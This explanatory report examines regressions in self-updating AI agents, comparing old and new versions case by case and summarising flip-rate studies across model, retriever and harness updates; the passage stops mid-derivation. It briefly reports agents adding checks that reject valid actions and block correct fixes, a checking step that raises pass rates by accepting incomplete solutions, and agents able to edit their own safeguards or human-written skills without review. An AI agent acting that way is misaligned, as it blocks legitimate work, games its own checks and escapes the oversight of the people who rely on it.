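# Regressions in self-updating AI agents: measuring new errors and deciding which updates to accept

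## What an agent changes when it updates itself, and how a higher score can hide new errors

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works on a task over many steps: it reads a file, runs a command, looks at the result and carries on until the task is done or it gives up. Some agents also change themselves between tasks. They rewrite their own instructions, save new procedures, edit their stored notes or retrain part of the model inside them, and they carry the changes into later work. The aim is to do better, and the usual check is whether the agent's score on a set of test tasks goes up. An agent can pass that check and still fail at tasks it used to complete. Engineers call such a loss a regression. (The word has nothing to do here with the statistical method of the same name.)

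### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own takes text in and puts text out. It has no memory between calls, and it can write a request to use a tool but cannot run the tool. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (Hugging Face, 2026) gives the practitioners' shorthand that an agent is a model plus a harness. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the prompts, the tools and their descriptions, the memory, and the code that executes tool calls and decides when to stop. Some engineers use "harness" only for that code and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". The broad sense is more useful for testing, since an edit to any of these parts can change what the agent does. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also counts permission limits and validators as part of the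 harness, so an agent free to edit any part of its harness could in principle edit its own safeguards.

The same model can behave very differently in two harnesses, so Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and the model working together. A score therefore applies to one pairing and goes out of date when either the harness or the model changes.

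### Four things a self-update can change

A self-update is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own prompts, code, tools, memory or weights. An agent that reads an error message and tries another command has not updated itself, because the message stays only in the context window (the text the model can see during one run) and is gone when the run ends. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "self-evolution" only for changes that persist across later tasks.

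*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the changes an agent makes to itself into four channels: model weights, workflow, skills and tools, and memory. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) instead groups prompts and memory under "context" and lists the overall architecture separately.

**Weights** are the numbers inside the language model that training adjusts. The agent in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) attempts 30 new tasks a day as a personal assistant, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt in words. A judge then picks which attempts to train on. Overnight training adjusts a small adapter, a set of weights added to the model's top eight layers, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The agent starts using the updated adapter the next morning.

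**Prompts and workflow** are the instructions and the order of steps the agent follows. Yu and colleagues use EvoAgentX on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The system sends records of failed runs to a second language model, which rewrites the workflow, often by adding a step that validates an intermediate result. The new step can be a sensible response to the failure that prompted it and still reject an unusual but valid action on a task that never needed the check.

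**Skills and tools** are what an agent knows how to do. A tool is a single action, such as running a command, while a skill is a set of instructions for a kind of job. Hermes Agent, built by the AI company Nous Research, stores its skills as text documents and loads them when relevant. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent writes a skill after working out a procedure worth repeating, finding a way around errors, or being corrected by a user. It can also patch or delete skills.

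**Memory** holds the agent's notes from earlier sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and existing notes, finds recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and reorganises the notes for later sessions to use.

The channels overlap. Nous Research calls skills the agent's "procedural memory" and uses "memory" for small facts that should always be in view. A rule such as "confirm the address before issuing a refund" could end up in a prompt, a skill, a memory note or, after enough training, the weights. Someone who reviews only the prompts would miss the rule if it were stored in any of the other three.

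### Old and new outcomes on the same tasks

Suppose an agent passes 800 of the 1,000 tasks in a test. It then updates itself, and the changed version passes 850. The changed version is called the candidate until it is accepted or rejected. When both versions are run on the same tasks, each task falls into one of four cells, depending on which versions pass it.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails | Total |
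|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 760 | 40 (broken) | 800 |
| **Old version fails** | 90 (fixed) | 110 | 200 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a paper on image classification, named the two cells where the versions disagree. A case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip. *RAGFlip* (2026) uses the same layout, with columns headed "Both", "Fixed" and "Broken", to compare old and new versions of the search component that finds documents for a language model.

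Accuracy is the share of all tasks passed. The old version's passes are the 760 plus the 40, and the candidate's are the 760 plus the 90. Subtract one from the other and the 760 cancels:

change in accuracy = (fixed − broken) / all tasks = 90/1,000 − 40/1,000 = 5 percentage points

So the change in accuracy equals positive flips minus negative flips, both as shares of all cases. The two totals give the difference between fixes and breaks, but not the number of breaks. An update that raises the number of solved tasks from 800 to 850 out of 1,000 might have fixed 50 tasks and broken none, or fixed 200 and broken 150. In the second case, the candidate solves every task the old version failed, and all its failures are on tasks that used to work. Both updates produce the same five-point gain. Telling them apart requires each version's result on each task, which a team no longer has if it keeps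 only the totals.

Yan and colleagues therefore treat a lower error rate and fewer negative flips as separate goals. For example, an exact copy of the old model has no negative flips, but it doesn't lower the error rate.

Cai and colleagues derive a version of the identity for agents whose results vary from run to run. They score each task between 0 and 1, write Z for the old agent's overall failure rate, and split the change in average score into two parts:

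change in average score = Z × (average change on failed tasks) + (1 − Z) × (average change on previously successful tasks)

With the counts above, Z is 0.2. The average change is 90/200 on the failed tasks and −40/800 on the successful ones. Weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05 again. This form also covers tasks that the old agent fails only some of the time. A task it fails three times in ten counts with weight 0.3 among the failures and 0.7 among the successes.

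### Why a broken task can cost more than one that never worked

The subtraction gives a break and a fix the same weight, but in use a break often does more harm than a fix does good. If the agent has never been able to reconcile a certain kind of invoice, someone in the office does it by hand. Once the agent has done it correctly for months, that person has probably stopped checking, and a payment script may read the agent's output directly, so any errors an update introduces go straight through. Yan and colleagues give the example of a new version of photo software that makes mistakes on a user's old pictures that the previous version did not make. Even if the new version makes fewer errors on average, each new error feels like a step backward. Users have formed a mental model, a learned sense of where the system works and where it fails, and the update has made part of it wrong without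 their knowing.

How much more a broken task should count than a fixed one is a judgement that depends on what the agent is used for. In the example, the update fixes 90 tasks and breaks 40, so it is not worth accepting if breaking one task does more harm than fixing 2.25 tasks does good.

Cai and colleagues don't add such a weight. They count an update as reliably adoptable if it raises the expected score over the whole range of tasks that users bring, even if it does worse on some tasks that used to work. The candidate with 850 passes meets that standard if the 1,000 tasks are representative. The standard seems fair when the same people receive the gains and the losses and the stakes are similar. It seems much less fair if one customer uses the agent only for the 40 broken tasks. But some of the 40 may be tasks that nobody has needed in a year, and a rule against breaking any task would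 give up 90 fixes to protect them.

### What carries over from software, and what does not

In software engineering, a new version of a program is backward compatible if whatever worked with the old version still works with the new one. Engineers check for this with regression tests, which they rerun after each change. Fu and colleagues argue that developers should treat a change to an agent's harness like a code change to a safety-critical system. Each proposed edit would come with a statement of the failure it targets, the properties it must preserve, the test that could prove it wrong and the way to reverse it. They worry that an agent could improve overall while getting worse at rare but important tasks. They also note that a higher score can itself be a sign of a problem, as when a new checking step raises the pass rate by accepting incomplete solutions.

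The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because an agent's output varies between runs. An ordinary regression test usually gives the same result each time if the code hasn't changed. In Anthropic's illustration, an agent may succeed at one task in 90% of attempts and at another in 50%, so a task that passed in one run may fail in the next with nothing changed. The table above records each task only as passed or failed. With real agents, some of the 40 may have failed by chance, and some of the 760 may have become less reliable but happened to pass.

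Agents also usually lack a written specification. A well-kept software library documents the behavior programmers can rely on, and they rely on anything else at their own risk. With an agent, users mostly rely on whatever it has been doing. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same initial description and form different ideas of how the agent should handle unusual cases, and recommends a test suite to resolve the difference. The suite then becomes the nearest thing to a specification, but it covers only the cases somebody thought to include. Fu and colleagues warn against mistaking a passed test for the full specification. Calling an agent "backward compatible" can therefore only mean that it is compatible on a chosen set of cases, within some margin for chance.

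### When the agent writes the update

All of this applies to any update, including one that engineers prepare over several months. Updates that an agent writes for itself differ in how often they happen, what triggers them and who reviews them.

Yan and colleagues remarked in 2020 that companies update trained models only sporadically, even though better ones keep appearing, because any regression risks breaking the software that depends on them. Self-updating agents change more often. The agent in *Learning through Discernment* gets a new adapter every night. In Hermes Agent, according to Nous Research's *Curator*, a background review runs about every ten turns and may rewrite any skill it learns from, including skills that people wrote by hand. A user can "pin" a skill, but this only prevents deletion, and the agent can still edit the text. A separate maintenance pass, weekly by default,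 archives skills that the agent made for itself and has not used for a while. Archived skills can be restored, but a skill used only once a year may well be in the archive when it is needed.

Agents usually update themselves in response to a recent failure. Hermes Agent writes skills after errors and corrections, and EvoAgentX rewrites its workflow from failed runs. Recent failures are a reasonable place to look for improvements, but relying on them favors current tasks over earlier ones. Yu and colleagues write the basic form of self-evolution as a search for the agent state with the lowest loss on the tasks it currently faces. The expression leaves out earlier tasks, so it doesn't penalize an edit that helps most today but damages something that worked last month. Anthropic describes human teams without tests as stuck in similar loops, where fixing one failure creates others, but an agent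 can go through the loop many times in a day.

Changes also often take effect before a person has seen them. Hermes Agent can hold each edit to a skill until the user approves it, but this setting is off by default. An automatic checker comments on the form of new skill text, for example when a document has grown too long, but it never blocks an edit. Developers using Anthropic's "dreaming" can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first. MOSS, which Cai and colleagues describe, is stricter. It rewrites an agent's source code but needs the user's approval before deployment, and it can roll back if the updated system fails its health checks. However, approval helps only as far as the reviewer can foresee a change's effects. Reviewers usually see only a few changed lines of text, and they would have to run the old and new versions side by side to find out that the change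 breaks 40 tasks.

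## How many working cases break when a model is replaced by a better one

Developers were replacing trained models with better ones long before agents began to rewrite themselves, and since 2019 several research groups have compared old and new versions case by case. In almost every comparison, the new version failed on some cases that the old one had handled. The reported rates range from under 1% to more than half, partly because papers define the rate differently. Some divide the number of negative flips by all the test cases, others only by the cases the old version got right. For the agent that passed 800 of 1,000 tasks before an update broke 40 of them, the negative flip rate is 4% by the first definition and 5% by the second. The two rates differ more when the old version was weak, because the second then divides by a much smaller number of cases.

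### Counts from 2019 to 2024

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of classifiers to predict whether a convicted person would reoffend, whether a patient would die in hospital and whether a borrower would fail to repay. One classifier in each pair learned from 200 examples and its replacement from 5,000. They used two methods, logistic regression and a simple neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They measured quality by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUC rose in all six comparisons, by between 0.04 and 0.14.

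The compatibility score, the share of the old classifier's correct answers that the new one also gets right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from logistic regression on hospital deaths, where the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77 but the new classifier was wrong about 60% of the patients the old one had been right about. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold a classifier uses to predict death, so a change in threshold may account for some of the loss. Going from 200 training examples to 5,000 is also a much bigger change than most updates.

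Yan and colleagues measured flips on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as a share of all test images. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one of the same design cut the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%, but it also broke 4.89% of the images, meaning that the old network classified them correctly and the new one did not. The new network must have fixed 9.28%, so it made about one new error for every two it corrected. Doubling the training data broke 3.98%. Replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with a 152-layer one still broke about 3%.

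Language classifiers gave similar figures. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) replaced BERT-base, an early language model, with four other models on four text classification tasks. The lowest negative flip rate was 1.98% of all cases. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, BERT-large gained 0.35 percentage points but broke 2.82% of cases, about eight times the gain. On a paraphrase task, another model, ELECTRA, scored 86.03%, the same as BERT-base, but still broke 5.39% of cases.

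In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied larger language models, retraining a small task-specific adapter each time the underlying model changed. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, rose from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all questions went from right to wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 24.45% to 33.09%, and 8.49% of all problems went from right to wrong. Because Llama 1 had solved fewer than a quarter of the maths problems, that was about 35% of its correct solutions, against 14% on HellaSwag.

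The choice of denominator also affects Echterhoff and colleagues' finding that updates with smaller gains cause more flips. The finding holds when flips are measured as a share of all cases, as they did. Their largest maths gain came from updating Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, which raised accuracy from 3.41% to 30.02% and broke only 2.01% of all problems. But those broken problems were 59% of the ones Phi 1 could solve, the largest proportional loss among their four maths updates.

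### Large opposite movements behind a small gain

Most of these counts use a single answer per question, so they don't account for variation between runs. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested four small open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, by asking each model 2,000 questions ten times. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, and were split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Llama 3.1 scored 38.6% against 37.0% for Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 47.7% against 44.9% for Qwen 2.5.

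Cacioli counted a question as changed only if the number of correct answers moved by more than the estimated run-to-run variation. By that standard, 11.0% of the questions improved between the two Llama versions and 10.3% deteriorated. For Qwen, 15.3% improved and 12.7% deteriorated. Much larger movements in both directions mostly cancelled out, leaving gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points. Most questions didn't change, largely because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong.

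The Llama percentages correspond to 426 changed questions, but elsewhere Cacioli reports 321 improved and 270 deteriorated, a total of 591. Cacioli does not explain the difference. The stated threshold is a change of more than 0.167 in the share of correct answers, which means at least two answers out of ten. The smaller total may reflect a stricter threshold of three answers out of ten, which would fit the effect sizes, but this is a guess. Qwen's totals agree, at 560.

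Two answers out of ten is a low threshold. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, two sets of ten attempts will differ by two or more correct answers about half the time, even if the model hasn't changed. Both Llama totals therefore probably include a good deal of noise. The larger changes are harder to explain by chance. About 300 Llama questions changed by at least four answers out of ten. Chance would produce only about 110 such changes, even if each of the 952 questions that weren't always right or always wrong had an even chance of being answered correctly. For Qwen, the median change among questions that changed was nine answers out of ten.

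Cacioli also checked the counts by shuffling the version labels many times. On Qwen, 254 questions deteriorated, which is below the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts, 299. If the shuffle swaps a question's two full sets of ten answers, as the percentiles suggest, it keeps the size of each change and randomises only the direction. About half of the 560 changed questions would then come out as losses, and 254 is a little under half. If so, the test shows that losses did not outnumber gains, but it leaves open how many of the losses were real. On Llama, both counts exceeded the shuffled figure of 229, but this result is less secure because 229 is about what 426 changed questions would give, and the counts Cacioli compared it with add up to 591.

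The losses varied by subject. Llama 3.1 did better than its predecessor in law, psychology and economics but worse in physics, where about two questions improved for every three that got worse. Qwen 3 did better in physics, psychology and economics but worse in law, where four questions improved for every five that got worse. Subject had a statistically clear but weak link to the direction of change, so most of the changes had some other source. Still, a law firm that moved to Qwen 3 because of its higher overall score could have ended up with a worse model for its own work. The correlation between the two models' sets of changes was only 0.11, so a list of the questions that changed for Llama would not have helped anyone testing Qwen.

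### Flip rates by task

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, ran a broader study with one answer per question. They tested five updates of open models with seven to nine billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH) and two sets of programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). Each cell below gives the negative flip rate as a share of the cases the old model got right, followed by the change in overall accuracy in percentage points.

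| Test | Qwen 2.5→3 | Llama 3→3.1 | Mistral 0.2→0.3 | Qwen 2→2.5 | Gemma 1.1→2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3% (+2.1) | 29.1% (−0.6) | 28.3% (+1.8) | 27.4% (+8.2) | 24.7% (+14.2) |
| GPQA | 41.5% (+4.5) | 29.4% (+1.1) | 30.2% (+1.3) | 44.9% (+2.5) | 47.2% (+7.6) |
| GSM8K | 2.6% (+3.1) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) |
| MATH | 5.2% (+7.5) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) |
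| HumanEval | 12.0% (+1.2) | 19.8% (+6.1) | 23.3% (+13.0) | 10.4% (+6.1) | 25.4% (+18.3) |
| MBPP | 13.5% (+2.8) | 10.1% (+2.2) | 14.0% (+9.4) | 11.7% (+8.5) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

An update that greatly improves a model's score can still break many cases that used to work. The Gemma update raised the HumanEval score by 18.3 points but broke a quarter of the programs that had worked before, while Qwen 3 gained only 3.1 points on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, and broke 2.6% of the answers its predecessor got right. Losses from the same update can also differ widely between tasks. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 lost 29% of its predecessor's correct answers.

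A user would notice some of these mistakes at once. Qwen 2.5 named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 named the howler monkey. In a word problem, a teacher gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. The old model correctly gave the weekly total as $7,425, but the new model answered $2,925, the total for a week with only one weekday.

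The multiple-choice rates probably overstate how much working ability was lost. GPQA questions have four options, and these models score close to the 25% that guessing would give, so many of the old model's correct answers may have been lucky. If the next version guesses wrong on the same question, that counts as a negative flip even though no working ability was lost. Judging each question by a single answer also adds noise. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, a quarter of the changes found this way were within normal variation. The programming rates avoid the guessing problem, since a program has to pass its tests, but they rest on few cases. HumanEval has 164 tasks, and each update broke between 10 and 17 of them.

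When the net change is small, its sign can also depend on how the test is run. For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, Cacioli found a gain of 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro, and Sheng and Lu found a loss of 0.6. They used different samples of questions, and Sheng and Lu read the answer directly from the model's option probabilities, while Cacioli sampled ten replies.

The old model's confidence in its correct answers is not a reliable guide to which ones an update will break. Sheng and Lu ranked those answers from least to most confident and scored how well the ranking picked out the ones the new model got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than a random order, and 1 is perfect. On MMLU-Pro the ranking scored between 0.74 and 0.84, so low confidence predicted regressions fairly well there. It scored 0.54 to 0.70 on the maths sets and 0.44 to 0.70 on the programming sets, which for some updates is worse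 than random. For the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which they analysed separately, the MMLU-Pro score was 0.30, meaning that confident answers were more likely to break. A team that rechecks only the cases where its old model had low confidence would miss many regressions, especially in code.

### Replacing only the retriever

An agent can also lose working cases when developers upgrade only its retriever, the component that finds documents for the language model. *RAGFlip* compares three newer retrievers with BM25, a long-established formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. It uses three collections of questions and five settings for the number of passages returned, from 1 to 50, and counts a query as a success if at least one returned passage is relevant. In all 45 combinations of retriever, collection and setting, the newer retriever succeeds on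 more queries than BM25 but fails on some that BM25 handled successfully.

When the retriever returned ten passages, replacing BM25 with E5 raised the number of successful queries on Natural Questions from 1,600 to 2,959. The change fixed 1,422 queries and broke 63, or 3.9% of BM25's successes, which most teams would accept. On a smaller set of financial questions, it broke 12.4% of BM25's successes. When the retriever could return only one passage, losses ranged from 8.6% to 37.5% across all the combinations.

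The share of broken cases also depends on how success is defined. Questions in HotpotQA, another of the collections, need facts from more than one passage. The newer retrievers broke about 2% of BM25's successes when a query counted as a success if any relevant passage was among the ten retrieved, and 12.3% to 17.3% when every relevant passage had to be there.

A lost passage doesn't always turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When a small language model answered the HotpotQA questions from the retrieved passages, only 15% to 21% of the broken queries went from a correct answer to an incorrect one, or at most 0.51% of all the queries on which BM25 had succeeded. The main reason was that the model had usually been wrong with the BM25 passages too. Of the 79 answers that had been right, 76 became wrong with the new passages. A stronger model would presumably get more answers right with the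 BM25 passages, so more of them could become wrong.

Smaller changes broke fewer working cases. Adjusting one of BM25's settings broke 20 or 23 of the 1,600 successes on Natural Questions, while switching to a new retriever broke 63 to 97.

### Commercial models

Nearly all the evidence on language models so far comes from small open ones, several of them years old. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) includes recent commercial models from Google and OpenAI. Each model graded the relevance of passages to search queries from 0 to 3, and the paper compares these grades with human ones. Every version received the same two sets of instructions. One asked for a grade directly, and the other had the model work through a list of questions about the passage.

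With the direct instructions, replacing Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 3.5 raised the share of grades that exactly matched the human ones from 46.80% to 54.10% on one set of queries and from 58.84% to 61.96% on another. However, 5.7% of judgements went from right to wrong. The paper describes this figure as a share of the judgements the older version had right, but its results indicate a share of all judgements. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, the reported figure was 28.0%, and exact matches fell by at least 20 points from a starting level of 56% to 60%. That fall means at least a third of the earlier matches were lost, so 28.0% can only be a share of all judgements. On that reading, the Flash Lite update lost roughly one in ten of the judgements that had been right.

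The effect of the GPT update also depended on the rest of the system. Exact matches on the first set of queries fell from 55.80% to 35.63% with the direct instructions, but rose from 38.95% to 45.06% with the list of questions. Repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models gave almost identical overall scores, so random variation doesn't explain shifts of this size. It could still explain some of the individual flips, because changes in opposite directions cancel in an overall score.

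These are the vendors' smaller and cheaper models, and case-by-case counts for their largest ones are much scarcer. Without those counts, a drop in the overall score still gives the minimum share of cases that broke. Cacioli cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. At least 33% of the questions therefore went from right to wrong, and more if the update also fixed some. When a score rises, the minimum is zero, so the score alone can't show whether any cases broke.

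Stronger models should break a smaller share of all cases on familiar benchmarks, because every negative flip is an error by the new version. A model that scores 95% cannot have broken more than 5% of the cases. A low share on an easy benchmark therefore doesn't show that the model will break few cases on harder tasks. Sheng and Lu left out closed models because their study required the models' internal values. Counting flips requires only the answers, so any customer can do it for a closed model while the vendor still offers the old version.

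### Why retraining breaks cases that worked

Ordinary training gives a new model no reason to keep the old one's successes. A classifier that predicts yes or no typically learns by minimising the log loss, which for one example is

loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and p is the probability the new model gives to yes. As Bansal and colleagues point out, the old model appears nowhere in the formula. An error on a case that used to work costs exactly as much as an error on a case that never did. (Some training methods add a term that does depend on the old model.)

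Many different models fit the same data about equally well, and retraining can produce a different one each time. Yan and colleagues compared two 152-layer networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. In another test they trained the same 18-layer network twice. The error rate barely moved, from 30.24% to 30.29%, but 6.44% of images broke, more than the 4.89% that broke in the upgrade to the 50-layer network. Xie and colleagues found that retraining BERT-base with a new random seed broke between 2.32% and 4.17% of cases, depending on the task. So some of the losses in a model update come from retraining itself and would have occurred without any change in design or data.

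Two such networks still agree far more than unrelated ones would. If the two 18-layer networks had made independent errors, about 21% of the images would have broken. Both networks get the easy images right, and the flips tend to fall on images where a group of similar networks is uncertain. But Yan and colleagues found that this uncertainty did not cleanly separate the images that flipped from the rest.

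Changes in training data and method also cause losses that are more systematic. Xie and colleagues saw more flips when the replacement had a different architecture or a different form of initial training than when it was only larger. Cacioli attributes the losses in physics and law to training that favored some subjects over others, which is plausible, though the study did not examine the training data. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab traced regressions to changes in how a model applied the same instructions. Newer versions sometimes read the criteria too strictly, gave one aspect too much weight or matched keywords superficially. A user could encounter such a change repeatedly, because it affects every case of the same type.

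Some apparent losses arise because any count that starts from the old version's successes will include some that were partly luck. Of the questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at least eight times out of ten, excluding those that both versions always got right, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Of those it answered correctly at most twice, 163 improved and none deteriorated. Cacioli attributes part of this to regression toward the middle, because a question near the top of the scale has little room to move except down.

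Starting from the old weights instead of training from scratch does not prevent new errors. Yan and colleagues trained two networks on photographs of plants and animals, both from the same pretrained weights. On 7.77% of images, the first network was right and the second was wrong. Continuing to train an old model on new data also produced these negative flips. An agent that retrains its own adapter every night faces much the same risk.

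## What breaks when agents rewrite their own prompts, tools, memory or weights

An agent that updates itself usually adapts to the tasks it is working on, so it tends to get worse at other kinds of tasks. Measured losses range from about two percentage points, for an agent that only revised its notes, to nearly every task, for coding agents that moved from fixing bugs to writing tests. Yu and colleagues call such losses "capability erosion", while others borrow the term "catastrophic forgetting" from research on neural networks.

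Most of the evidence is average scores on old tasks. As with model updates, a drop in the average is only a lower bound on the share of cases that broke.

### Prompts and workflows

Yu and colleagues ran their customer-service experiment on the τ²-bench benchmark. They used a language model to sort the tasks into simple ones, with a single goal and little branching, and complex ones, with several dependent steps. They used the simple tasks to build a starting workflow for each of the three simulated companies, then let EvoAgentX rewrite it for up to three rounds using a fifth of the complex tasks. The workflow accumulated validation steps, and on simple tasks it began to reject valid actions and abandon conversations it could have recovered.

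With GPT-5.1, the evolved workflows solved an average of 41.8% of the simple tasks, against 52.8% for workflows that evolved under instructions to preserve what had worked. Both scores were measured after evolution, and the published tables omit the starting workflow's score, so the 11-point gap can't show how much the agent lost. The gap also comes from only 68 simple tasks and one round of evaluation, and the percentages work out at 27 successes against 35.

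Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, did record starting scores. They gave agents built on Gemini 3.6 Flash a stream of tasks in blocks of 50, each block containing one kind of task. After every block they tested the agent on separate tasks of every kind in the stream, including kinds it had not met yet. Most of these scores average eight attempts at each of 50 tasks. The study covers three methods of self-update:

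- GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt, which the agent reads at the start of every task.
- Meta-Harness has a coding agent edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the code that controls the agent.
- ReasoningBank leaves the prompt alone. It saves a note after each task and retrieves the most similar note when a new task arrives.

One stream began with two blocks of database questions, which the agent answered by writing queries. Before these blocks, the agent scored about 52% on BFCL-Miss, a set of tool-use tasks in which the user has left out a detail and the agent should ask for it. After them, it scored 6.8 points lower under GEPA and 4.8 points lower under Meta-Harness, although it had not worked on any BFCL-Miss tasks in between.

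The new prompts suggest why. Both methods had added instructions suited to database tasks to the global prompt, such as inspecting the available data and testing every command before submitting an answer. On BFCL-Miss, these instructions led the agent to search for the missing detail with its tools when it should have asked the user. This probably explains only part of the 6.8-point fall, because the starting agent held back its tools and asked the user in just 4% to 6% of these tasks, which leaves little room for a drop that large. Scores based on 400 attempts can also move by two or three points by chance.

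### Coding agents that changed jobs

The losses were much larger in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2026). They improved the harness of a simple coding agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on one kind of work, then evolved the best version for five more rounds on another. The kinds of work were fixing reported bugs (SWE-Bench), writing tests that expose a bug (SWT-Bench) and adding new features (FeatureBench). They used Meta-Harness and a similar method, AHE, in which one agent diagnoses past runs and another edits the harness. The unmodified agent scored 82% on both SWE-Bench and SWT-Bench.

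| First job | Second job | Method | First-job score at its peak | First-job score after the second job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Writing tests | AHE | 96% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | Writing tests | Meta-Harness | 94% | about 2% |
| Fixing bugs | Adding features | AHE | 96% | about 68% |
| Fixing bugs | Adding features | Meta-Harness | 94% | 32% |
| Writing tests | Adding features | Meta-Harness | 100% | 62% |

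The peak scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best of several rounds, measured on the same 50 tasks that the harness evolved on. But this inflation doesn't fully explain the drop after the second round of changes, since every score in the last column is below the unmodified agent's 82%.

Zhao, Zhang and Li suggest that related jobs interfere less with each other, but the results don't consistently show this. Feature work lowered bug-fixing scores less than test writing did. Under Meta-Harness, however, feature work lowered the bug-fixing agent's score by 66% and the test-writing agent's by only 38%, even though fixing bugs and adding features both involve changing a project's source code.

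The model's weights stayed the same, so a score of zero doesn't mean the model had forgotten how to fix bugs. The researchers compared the harness code before and after and read the records of tasks that went from pass to fail. They traced 87.1% of these failures to checks designed for the new job. For example, a harness tuned for writing tests may accept only patches that contain tests, so it blocks a correct bug fix at submission. Another 8.2% came from a changed order of work, such as writing a regression test and then undoing any edits to the source code. Changes to the agent's budget for a task explained 0.6%. Removing the new checks would presumably restore most of the lost ability.

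### Skills and memory

Losses are smaller when the agent stores what it learns as separate entries. Yu and colleagues had an agent work through algebra, then geometry, then number theory, with 500 training problems in each. The agent kept a bank of up to 30 written skills, and once the bank was full, each new skill replaced the least-used one. They report that algebra scores declined as the agent moved on to later subjects. Their tables give scores only from the end of the sequence, when the ordinary agent was 0.3 to 2.6 points behind a version that protected its useful old skills.

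Memory is the only channel with a reported average before and after. Two small OpenAI models kept a sheet of strategy notes for maths problems and updated it on 30 training problems per topic. When the agents moved on to geometry after adapting to three other topics, their average score on those three fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, or about 28 fewer correct answers out of 1,200. Chance could explain much of a difference that small.

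Retrieval limits the damage because a note affects only the tasks that retrieve it. This protection fails when two kinds of task look alike but need opposite behaviour. Chen and colleagues followed BFCL-Miss with BFCL-Base, which uses the same tools and similar wording, except that the user has supplied every detail and the agent is penalised for unnecessary questions. By the end of the BFCL-Base block, 52% of BFCL-Miss tasks retrieved a note from BFCL-Base, which was in effect advice to go ahead without asking. The agent's BFCL-Miss score fell from 12.5 points above its starting level to 4.5 points above.

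A stricter similarity threshold would not have helped. On a scale where 1 means identical, the closest match to a BFCL-Miss request averaged 0.837 among other BFCL-Miss requests and 0.840 among BFCL-Base requests.

### Weights, and why the direction of an update matters

Yu and colleagues tested weight updates by having two small open models train themselves on four-option medical exam questions, first in anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. At each stage, the model wrote out its reasoning on up to 1,000 questions, and the researchers trained an adapter on the attempts that reached the right answer. They report that performance on earlier subjects declined steadily. By the end, Llama 3.2 scored 68.9% on anatomy, compared with 70.3% for a copy trained with a penalty for changing the weights that had mattered most for earlier subjects. Qwen 3 scored 29.4%, compared with 30.5% for its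 penalised copy, but guessing would give about 25%, so its score had little room to fall.

They also derive a formula for when a small update does harm. Suppose the agent's current settings R are the best available nearby for its old tasks. A small change Δ then alters the loss on those tasks, a measure of error, by approximately

change in old loss ≈ (slope of old loss) · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The slope is the rate at which the old loss changes as each setting changes. H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, so the first term disappears. An update that considers only the new tasks moves against their gradient g, the direction in which the new loss rises fastest, by a step of size η. Putting Δ = −ηg into the formula leaves

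increase in old loss ≈ (η²/2) × gᵀHg

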